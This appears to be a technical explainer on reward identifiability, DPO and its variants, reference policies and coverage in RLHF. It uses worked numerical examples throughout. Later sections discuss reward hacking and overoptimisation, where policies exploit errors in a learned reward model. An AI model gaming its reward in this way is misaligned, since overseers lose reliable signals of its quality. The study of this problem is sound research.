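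A single environment is sometimes enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the person has a deadline, because their choices then change as time runs out. Kim and colleagues found the exact conditions under which this works in environments without randomness, and Cao and colleagues extended them. In one simple case, the person can stay at the starting state and can reach every other state within d steps. If the step rewards do not change over time and the analyst knows the reward for the final state, observing the person's policy over at least d + 1 steps then determines the reward up to a constant.

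Randomness can prevent a person's behavior from revealing their reward function. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one state earns 10 more than all the others, but the next state is drawn at random whatever the person does. The person has no reason to prefer any action, so they behave exactly as they would if every state were equally good. Changing the discount rate would not reveal the difference, since their actions would still have no effect on the next state.

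Randomness also makes it harder to use a reward in a new environment. Suppose a path crosses a stream that is dry half the time and flooded the other half. Rewards of +1 for dry and −1 for flooded average zero, and so does the reverse. If new drainage keeps the path dry 90% of the time, the averages become +0.8 and −0.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transitions differ from the old, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can have any average value. Their proof applies to rewards that depend on the state the person reaches, as in this example.

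The results above also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that earlier work on identifiability makes the same assumption, although some algorithms allow for hyperbolic discounting, in which the same delay matters more when it comes sooner.

### Separating values from ways of choosing

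New environments only help if the analyst knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the analyst has to infer this as well. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person's behaviour comes from a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions, including any biases.
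2. Any reward fits any behaviour if the analyst may choose the planner. For example, one planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.
3. A preference for simple explanations does not rule out absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Several absurd pairs are almost that simple. One combines a reward of zero with the planner from step 2. Another assumes a perfectly rational planner and a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person in fact does.
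4. Simplicity does not settle the sign of the reward either. If a person tries to maximise R, then a planner that does the reverse, combined with −R, gives the same behaviour and takes only a little more code.
5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes.

They conclude that an analyst needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake that do not come from observation alone. The zero-reward pair resembles the extreme case of the exchange identity, where the reference accounts for all the behaviour, except that here the whole process of choosing can account for it.

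Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that an agent with no information about the reward risks at least half of the greatest possible loss, whatever policy it follows. If an agent must pick one of two buttons, each with a reward anywhere from −1 to 1, it could lose 2 by picking the wrong one. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better.

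The fifth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They point out that biases are complex. In one experiment, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the behaviour is also complex, so the reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. This might be true if the brain contains something like a reward and a planner.

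One could also object that the same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics. A physicist could explain the history of the universe with an initial state that lists every event and a law that does nothing, yet most scientists still trust simplicity to find better laws. The objection has some force, but physicists can test a proposed law by predicting the results of new experiments. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation can favour one pair over another.

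The fourth step depends on how strictly one applies simplicity. If reversing both signs takes ten extra bits of code, and each bit halves the prior probability, the original pair is about 1,000 times more probable than the reversed one. But a different programming language could favour the reversed pair.

In practice, analysts get around the problem by assuming a planner. The Bradley–Terry model and maximum-entropy methods both assume that people usually choose what is better and err at random. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless, since people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, which suggests they share some of the necessary assumptions. Asking people about their values still requires an assumption, because their answers are also behaviour and can change with the order of the questions.

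### What a judge compares

Even a noisily rational judge could be comparing different things. The usual model assumes that judges add up the rewards in each clip. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that judges compare regret instead, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, set out both rules. Each uses the exponential formula for choices, but they score a clip differently:

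summed reward: Σ γᵗ·r(t)

regret: Σ γᵗ·A*(s, a), where A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, and V*(s) is the value of behaving optimally from s onwards. Their difference, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is therefore zero for optimal actions and negative for all others.

Suppose a judge whose true reward is P sees two clips of the walker, one stepping onto the left road and one stepping onto the right. Neither clip reaches the park, so both have a summed reward of zero, and a judge who adds up rewards would pick each half the time. A judge who compares regret would pick the left clip 71% of the time, because the left road leads to the park. An analyst who assumes that this judge adds up rewards will conclude that the left road itself is worth 0.9 more, which is reward L, and will make the wrong prediction when the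 destinations swap. The table's result for clips therefore holds only if judges add up rewards. If they compare regret, clips leave potential shaping undetermined, just as demonstrations do.

Regret is still calculated as if the agent will behave optimally after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that judges instead imagine how this particular agent would behave. Two judges with the same values may then disagree about whether a car should take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland, because one trusts its driving and the other expects it to swerve.

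They used simulated driving to test whether such beliefs affect the answers. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with a faster and a more cautious option in each pair. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

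People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the one who had seen good driving. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence, so the effect on ordinary judgements could be different. A crash video might also make people more worried about danger in general, as well as lowering their opinion of this car. Even so, an analyst who ignored the videos would infer that the groups had different values.

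Dandekar and colleagues also used simulated judges to test which beliefs about the agent lead to the best-trained agent. The agent had to cross a small grid with two cliffs and acted at random some fraction of the time. The table compares its average return when the judge assumed it never acted at random with its average return when the judge knew the correct fraction.

| Fraction of random actions | Judge assumes none | Judge knows the fraction |
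|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs helped when the agent was very unreliable, but at a fraction of 0.1 the judge who wrongly assumed a perfect agent produced better results. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about the agent's limitations, or showing them its current behaviour before they answer. This would at least help an analyst know what the judges believed.

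### Telling a convention from an assumption

When several reward functions fit the preference data, the analyst has to choose among them. Skalse and colleagues' framework suggests checking whether all of them would lead to the same decision. If so, the choice is a harmless convention. Otherwise, it is an assumption that needs evidence. The answer can depend on what the reward is used for.

The constant for each prompt is a convention when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt, because it changes all their scores by the same amount. It becomes an assumption if the developer discards every response that scores below 3. In the earlier example, this cutoff would remove both cooking answers and keep both legal ones, but adding 3 to the cooking scores would keep those answers too and still fit every judgement. In tasks with many steps, adding a constant to every step's reward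 can also matter. If the agent can choose when to finish, an extra point per step rewards it for taking longer.

Doubling every reward keeps responses in the same order, so the choice of scale is only a convention when rewards are used for ranking. Averaging two reward models, however, assumes that their scales are comparable. If one model scores response A 1.0 higher than B and the other scores B 0.6 higher than A, A has the higher average, but doubling the second model's rewards puts B ahead. Scale also matters in training with a KL penalty, where doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

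The choice of reference distribution makes no difference if the canteen manager only wants to predict next week's sales from the same counter, because both references, each combined with its own inferred rewards, predict the same sales. The choice matters if she plans to stock the three dishes equally. If the uniform reference is correct, the sales shares will stay the same. If the tray shares are the correct reference, A will fall from 60% to 19% of sales and C will rise from 10% to 47%. She therefore needs to find out which reference is correct before she orders the food.

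## The reference policy in language-model training

A developer training a language model on preference data chooses the reference, so unlike the canteen manager, they don't have to find out which one is correct. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training, and the developer can calculate the probability it gives to any response. The choice still affects both the trained policy and any reward that someone later derives from that policy.

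### The best policy under a KL penalty

The final step of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises this objective for each prompt x:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π_ref the reference policy and β the temperature. The forward rule gives the best balance between reward and KL divergence, so the best policy is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is again the normalising constant, here a sum over every possible response to the prompt. A reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds relative to another by about 2.72 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

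*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a tilt of the reference towards high-reward responses. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Language models normally give every string of text some probability, so in practice the difficulty is with very rare responses. A response that the reference gives one time in a billion needs a reward about 21β higher than one it nearly always gives for the two to become equally common.

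Z(x) is a sum over too many possible texts to compute, so developers move toward the best policy by sampling responses, scoring them and gradually adjusting the model. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that this takes a lot of computing and careful tuning, because the model must keep generating new responses throughout training.

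### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. Any policy that gives every response some probability is the best policy for its own implicit reward, so a developer can adjust the policy directly until its implicit reward fits the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l. Both answer the same prompt, so β·log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. The loss for each pair is then:

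loss = −log σ( β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Every term in the loss is easy to calculate. Training tends to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Gopalan and colleagues note that the chosen response can still become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. Each step is weighted by the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the judge would make the opposite choice.

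Suppose a judge prefers A to B 75% of the time, so the implicit rewards should differ by 1.10. If the reference gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, the trained policy will produce A three times as often as B. At β = 0.1 the log-odds must be ten times larger, so A becomes 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely as B. This value of β is realistic. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, chose β from 0.01 and 0.1 for the standard methods in their experiments. The policy can therefore end up almost never producing B over A, even though the judge prefers B 25% of the time, but training may stop well before that point. RLHF with the same reward and β has the same optimum.

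If the reference instead produces B ten times as often as A, the best policy at β = 1 produces ten Bs for every three As, even though the implicit reward still favours A by 1.10. Changing the reference changes the policy here because the comparisons fix the reward gap, whereas in the canteen it changed the inferred rewards because the observed shares were fixed. But anyone who received only the trained policy, and assumed that the reference produced A and B equally often, would conclude that B was the better response.

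### Several policies with the same loss

The comparisons may not determine a unique policy. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that several policies can minimise the DPO loss, although only one of them has an implicit reward that matches the true reward up to a constant. This happens because Bradley–Terry scores do not always have a unique best fit, a problem that also affects ordinary reward models.

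For example, suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B, C and D a probability of 25% each, and β is 1. Judges prefer A to B and C to D, each 75% of the time, and never compare responses across the two pairs. A policy with probabilities of 37.5%, 12.5%, 37.5% and 12.5% minimises the loss, but so does one with 67.5%, 22.5%, 7.5% and 2.5%, because both give odds of three to one within each pair. If A and C are equally good, only the first policy is right. Training starts from the reference policy, so it may well end near the first policy.

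Responses that appear in no pair have a similar problem. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, note that if a good response is missing from the data, the DPO loss gives no direct signal to make it more likely. They state a theorem that a step of gradient descent leaves its probability unchanged. That cannot hold exactly for a neural network, where responses share parameters, but any change would be a side effect of training on other responses.

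Hong and colleagues propose replacing the Bradley–Terry model with an energy-based preference model, which always has a unique best fit. They report that a training method based on it consistently outperformed DPO on public benchmarks. A unique fit removes the ambiguity, but it leads to the right policy only if the new model describes the judges' choices well.

### Rejected responses from another source

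When chosen and rejected responses come from separate sources, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score is the log ratio of their probabilities, as with the reward models discussed earlier. Pan and colleagues work out what this means for DPO. Setting the implicit reward equal to the log ratio and solving for the policy gives:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_chosen(y|x) / π_rejected(y|x) )^(1/β)

The right-hand side still has to be rescaled to sum to one. The result requires the chosen and rejected responses to be independent, but it doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

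At β = 1 this has the form of the reference ratio method for proteins. In that method, the denominator came from sampling the same fragment library that supplied the starting distribution. The equivalent condition in DPO is that the rejected responses come from the reference policy. If they do, π_ref cancels and the trained policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses.

Suppose the reference policy produces three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they make up 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of the chosen responses. The table shows the trained policy when the rejected responses come from the reference, and when they come from another model that produces the three responses with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

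| β | Rejected responses from the reference | Rejected responses from the other model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.63, 0.28, 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.05, 0.18, 0.77 | 0.72, 0.24, 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 |

In the right-hand column, the third response becomes less likely after training, even though it is chosen most often. It makes up half of the chosen responses but 70% of the rejected ones, so its ratio is 0.71. The first response makes up only a fifth of the chosen responses, but that is twice its share of the rejected ones, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.63. A lower β amplifies the effect of the ratio. Even when the rejected responses match the reference policy, the trained policy overshoots the chosen distribution if β is below 1.

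The other model writes the third response often, but nothing in the example implies that the response is bad. As with reward models, the danger is greatest when the labels show only which model wrote each response.

Pan and colleagues are less concerned about rejected responses. They argue that two rejected distributions can lead to similar policies if they differ only where chosen responses are rare. In their experiments, changing the quality of the rejected responses alone made little difference, whereas better chosen responses consistently helped. This is useful evidence about quality, but their argument does not cover the example above, because the two rejected distributions differ most on the response that is chosen most often. A developer could greatly change the ratio without changing the quality of the rejected responses, or change their quality with little effect on the ratio.

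They also examine a form of online training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model generates the rejected ones. This is essentially the same as supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen responses. One would expect this from the top row of the table, since imitation also aims for the chosen distribution.

### A policy with too few parameters

The formulas so far assume that training can give each response any probability. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others too. Gopalan and colleagues ask what DPO does when no setting of the parameters produces an implicit reward equal to the true one.

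They prove that DPO then comes as close to the true preferences as it can with the implicit rewards that the policy's parameters can produce, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues found a parallel result for reward models.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference gives each a probability of one third, and the policy has a single parameter, θ:

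π = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) / (e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1)

Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Up to an additive constant, the implicit rewards of the three responses are βθ, −βθ and 0. The true rewards, after subtracting 1 from each, are 1, 2 and 0, so no value of θ can make the implicit rewards match them.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. Judges prefer the first 73% of the time, so the reward gap between the two should be 1, and training sets βθ to 1. This lowers the implicit reward of the second response to −1, although it is the best of the three. The few comparisons that include it have too little weight to prevent this.

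Gopalan and colleagues prove the reversal for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference, but the example is simple enough to calculate at β = 1:

| Training | First response | Second response | Third response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs first and third | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs first and second | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
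| DPO, nearly all pairs second and third | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 2.75 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the second row, training makes the policy worse than the reference. The judges are the same in every row, the data is unlimited, and the reference covers all three responses equally, so neither more comparisons in the same proportions nor better coverage would help. The policy in the fourth row has a higher average reward than RLHF, but it moves further from the reference than is optimal under the KL penalty.

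RLHF cannot reduce the average true reward in this way if its reward model is accurate, because it can always leave the policy unchanged and incur no penalty. Assuming an accurate reward model is generous, since a reward model also has a limited number of parameters, and if it can't fit the preferences exactly, its scores will depend on the pair counts too. The example therefore counts against DPO only to the extent that a separate reward model can fit the preferences better than the policy can.

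Gopalan and colleagues' solution, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward during training. These numbers can account for parts of the reward that the policy cannot express. AuxDPO penalises adjustments that would affect the direction in which RLHF moves the policy, so that the adjustments do not account for the whole reward. In the three-response example, the first two responses must therefore have the same adjustment, while the third can have its own. Adjustments of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, with θ at −0.5/β, fit all three pairs exactly, so the pair counts no longer affect the result. For large β, RLHF gives the same θ. At β = 1, AuxDPO sets θ to −0.5, about half of RLHF's value of about −1.0.

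Before training with DPO or AuxDPO, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, it answered 46.6% correctly with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. A second test measured how often three models gave the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one. AuxDPO did better than DPO in all twelve comparisons, although another variant, IPO, did better than AuxDPO in one.

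These gains are large, especially on unfamiliar data. However, the comparisons did not vary the pair counts, so they do not establish that AuxDPO helped by removing DPO's dependence on those counts. The extra numbers might also have compensated for mistakes in the preference labels.

### When the reference favours the rejected response

DPO measures the policy's progress relative to the reference. Yuan and colleagues describe a problem that arises when the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are −3 under the reference and −1 under the current policy, with β at 1. The policy still produces the rejected response 2.7 times as often as the chosen one. But its implicit reward is already higher by 2 for the chosen response, so the pair's weight in training is only 0.12, compared with 0.73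 without a reference.

Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, the reference model assigned a higher probability to the rejected response, even when it had already been trained on preferences.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the reference favours the rejected response. If judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and the reference produces B 20 times as often as A, the best policy under the KL penalty at β = 1 still produces B 6.7 times as often, so DPO is doing what its derivation requires. This would be reasonable if A were in the wrong language and the judges had overlooked it, but less reasonable if A were just longer. Every additional word lowers the probability of a complete response, so a long answer can be much less likely than a short one of the same quality.

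Their alternative, HyPO, keeps the reference when it favours the chosen response and treats it as neutral otherwise. In the example with A and B, HyPO's best policy produces A about twice as often as B. HyPO treats a pair differently depending on which response the judge chose, so it does not correspond to any single reference policy, and the implicit reward formula no longer recovers the reward exactly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify errors when the label is wrong and the reference is right.

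They compared it with methods that use a fixed reference, a moving one or none. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model judges responses against its own.

| Starting model | Fixed (DPO) | Moving (TR-DPO) | None (SimPO) | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6% | 24.9% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1% | 36.5% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
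| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3% | 31.8% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

The fixed reference came last of the four every time. Using no reference worked better than using a moving one for Mistral, and slightly worse for Llama. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the reference, because SimPO also handles length differently and adds a target margin. HyPO's scores benefit from a fixed margin and from a better reference, a model already trained with SimPO. On the Llama models, HyPO's average advantage over DPO was 8.9 percentage points with these additions and 4.7 without them.

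### Moving the reference

A developer can replace the reference with a more recent version of the policy as training proceeds. If training reaches the optimum each time, each round multiplies the current reference by exp(r/β), so after k rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(k·r/β). This is the best policy for a reference fixed at π_ref and a temperature of β/k.

With DPO, replacing the reference with the newly trained policy after each round amounts to counting the same preferences again. If a judge prefers A to B 75% of the time, the first reference gives them equal probability, and β = 1, the trained policy's odds of A over B are 3 to 1 after one round, 9 to 1 after two and 27 to 1 after three. B's probability keeps shrinking toward zero unless the developer stops.

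In practice, training rarely reaches the optimum in each round, so a moving reference may also change the path training takes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) studied reference resets in RLHF on a summarisation task in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that resets led training to flatter regions, where small changes to the model's parameters have little effect on its reward, and that the reward model was more accurate there.

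Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, give a statistical reason for moving the reference. They train a reward model to judge unfinished solutions to maths problems, using only whether each finished solution was correct. The model's score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is proportional to the log of the ratio of its own probability for that token to the reference's. The reference can be the original fine-tuned model or the behaviour policy, the version that generated the latest solutions.

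Gao and colleagues argue that when the original model is the reference, estimates from the latest solutions need weights to correct for the difference between that model and the behaviour policy. If the original model gives a token a probability of 30% and the behaviour policy gives it 1%, the token rarely appears but has a weight of 30 when it does. A few such tokens can make the estimates very noisy. When the behaviour policy is the reference, every weight is 1.

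The table shows the average accuracy on five sets of maths problems, with eight attempts at each problem.

| Model | Original model as reference | Behaviour policy as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.8% | 4.8% |

Qwen improved on all five sets, while Llama improved on three and got slightly worse on two. The models are small, and the gains are modest. The labels came from automatic checks of the answers, so the result may not carry over to human preferences.

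Moving the reference changes what the score means. Suppose the reward model gives a token a probability of 60%. If the reference is the original model, which gave the token 30%, the log ratio is 0.69. If the reference is a later behaviour policy that also gives it 60%, the log ratio is zero, although the token is just as good. A score from a moving reference indicates how the latest policy should change, so scores from different stages of training are not comparable unless the corresponding references were saved.

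Developers can also use several references at once. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a method that calculates the DPO loss separately for each reference and takes a weighted average. The developer then has to choose the weights.

### Training without a reference

SimPO, the method without a reference in the earlier table, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. Its loss for each pair is:

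loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|)·log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|)·log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the target margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected response's. A 200-token response with an average log-probability of −0.4 scores higher than a 100-token response with an average of −0.5, even though the longer text is less likely as a whole.

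*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives this loss from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the temperature. Solving for the reward gives α·log π(y|x) plus a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, as in DPO. The paper then sets α to β/|y| and adds the margin.

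Strictly, a temperature that depends on length leaves an extra term of β·(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|) in the comparison. With β = 2 and responses of 100 and 200 tokens, the term is only 0.01, so the equivalence is nearly exact for long responses.

As with the taxi routes, maximising entropy means staying close to a uniform distribution. SimPO therefore still has an implicit reference, which assigns equal probability to fluent sentences and random strings of the same length. This does little harm when training uses a fixed set of sensible responses, but it could matter much more when the policy generates its own.

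Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training two Pythia models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. During training, a reward model scored the summaries each model generated, and the models also received an entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well with a KL penalty, the smaller model overoptimised at every strength of the bonus, exploiting errors in the reward model instead of writing better summaries. At a tenth of that rate, summaries from the stable runs won about 50–55% of comparisons with human-written ones, up from 30–35% before training. But training without the bonus also reached about 50%, so the bonus probably contributed little.

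The larger model did worse than the smaller one. None of its versions trained with an entropy bonus beat the starting model, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸, whereas a KL penalty gave good results at 10⁻⁶ with the same number of steps. Both models finished at almost the same KL divergence from their starting points, yet only the larger one collapsed, so distance from the reference doesn't reliably indicate how far a model can safely move. The KL penalty needed careful tuning, since a run with a poorly chosen β also overoptimised.

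The KL penalty discourages strange text much more strongly than an entropy bonus does. Suppose the policy comes to assign half its probability to a string that the reference would produce once in 10⁶⁰ tries. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 6.9 from that string's reward. An entropy bonus with the same β and no length adjustment adds 0.03.

Some developers now omit both the reference policy and the KL penalty when a program can check the answers. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) follows recent work in setting β, the penalty's weight, to zero when rewards come from such checks. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve the results. But they warn that removing it risks reward hacking, or exploiting errors in the reward, when the score comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge.

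Setting β to exactly zero also removes the reference's influence over which correct answer the policy gives. Suppose the reference gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.6. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the correct answers, which keeps their original 3-to-1 ratio. At zero, every way of splitting the probability between them is equally good, and the outcome depends on where training started and how it proceeded.

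Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions without specifying a reference policy. In their experiments, the gradient penalty outperformed a KL penalty whether the reward came from a reward model, rules or a language-model judge. Their theoretical argument is weaker, because it assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. They also note that a flat region can still be wrong.

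## When the responses sampled differ from the responses scored

Developers train a reward model on responses from one policy, then use it to score responses from another. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) note that theorists can measure a learned reward's error as an average over responses from the reference policy. Optimisation raises the probability of the responses with the highest learned reward, and these are likely to include the ones that the reward model overrates. A learned reward can therefore have a small average error and still produce a bad policy.

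### A rare error that optimisation finds

Suppose every response to a prompt is equally good, with a true reward of 0. The learned reward is correct for 99% of the reference policy's responses and 10 too high for the other 1%, so its average error is 0.1. The policy that maximizes the learned reward under the KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. At β = 1, this factor is about 22,000 for the overrated responses, and their share rises from 1% to 99.6%. The average learned reward rises from 0.1 to 9.96, but the average true reward stays at 0. At β = 5, the factor is 7.4, and the overrated responses make up about 7%.

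The mistake does users little harm in this example because the true reward is flat. Suppose instead that the overrated responses have a true reward of −3 and a learned reward of 7, which is still an error of 10. At β = 1, they make up 92% of the optimised policy's responses, and the average true reward falls from −0.03 to −2.75.

If 1% of the reference's responses were overrated, training would probably correct this large an error, provided the reward model could tell those responses from ordinary ones. Among 10,000 pairs of responses drawn from the reference, about 198 would contain one of each kind. In the flat example, judges would split evenly on those pairs, while the learned reward predicts that the overrated response almost always wins. But the overrated responses can be far rarer than 1%. At β = 0.1, an error of 10 multiplies a response's odds by about 10⁴³, so the policy would almost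 always produce the overrated response even if its reference probability were 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low for it to appear in any dataset.

### Coverage and regret

Coverage is the degree to which the sampled data include the cases on which the reward will be used. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, express it as a density ratio. If μ is the distribution of the sampled responses and π is the policy of interest, the coverage coefficient is:

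C(π) = largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x)

A coefficient of 1 means the two distributions are the same, and a large one means poor coverage. In the flat example, C is 99.6%/1%, or about 100, at β = 1. No response is more than C(π) times as likely under π as under μ, so the average error under π is at most C(π) times the average error under μ.

This gives a bound on regret, which here means how much worse a policy does on the true objective (true reward minus the KL penalty) than the best policy. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward, π̂ the best policy for the learned reward, and ε the average absolute error under μ. Then:

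regret ≤ (C(π*) + C(π̂)) · ε

The learned reward can undervalue π* by at most C(π*)·ε on average, and overvalue π̂ by at most C(π̂)·ε. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* on the learned objective, only these two errors can make it worse on the true one. (An analyst has to choose the constant for each prompt before measuring ε.)

In the flat example, π* is the reference policy and its coefficient is 1, so the bound is 100.6 × 0.1, or about 10.1. The actual regret is 4.6, which is the KL penalty the policy incurs without any gain in true reward. At β = 5, the bound is 0.79 and the regret is 0.39.

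Whether a low error guarantees low regret depends on whether the data distribution is fixed first. If it is, and every response has probability at least m, the error on any single response is at most ε/m. Regret is then at most 2ε/m, which shrinks to zero as the error does. But if the error is fixed first, however small, some data distribution still allows large regret. Suppose responses that the reward model overrates by 10 make up ε/10 of the data. The average error is ε, yet with a small enough β the policy will produce almost only those responses. If they are bad, the regret is large.

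Language models are much closer to the second case. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The first guarantee would require an average error well below that.

A KL penalty helps if the comparisons came from the reference policy. If the learned rewards span a range R and the penalty has weight β, the optimal policy can make a response at most exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. For R = 10, this limit is about 7.4 at β = 5 and about 22,000 at β = 1, so the guarantee weakens exponentially as β falls.

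Keeping the KL divergence itself small guarantees less, because it is an average over responses. Song and colleagues point out that a policy with a bounded KL divergence can still have an exponentially large density ratio. For example, a policy with a divergence of 0.2 can give 1% probability to a response that the reference would produce once in 130 billion tries.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover every possible policy. For RLHF, it is enough that the data cover the policies within some KL distance of the reference. RLHF samples from the current policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to any strange responses the policy starts to produce. The DPO loss includes only the responses in the dataset, so a policy can minimise it while putting most of its probability on other responses. The policy's KL divergence from the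 reference can even be infinite, although the derivation of DPO starts from a KL penalty.

### Overoptimisation in experiments

Overoptimisation occurs when further training against a learned reward lowers the true reward. Measuring it with people would be expensive, because each stage of training would need many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

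They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, with the proxy as the judge. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

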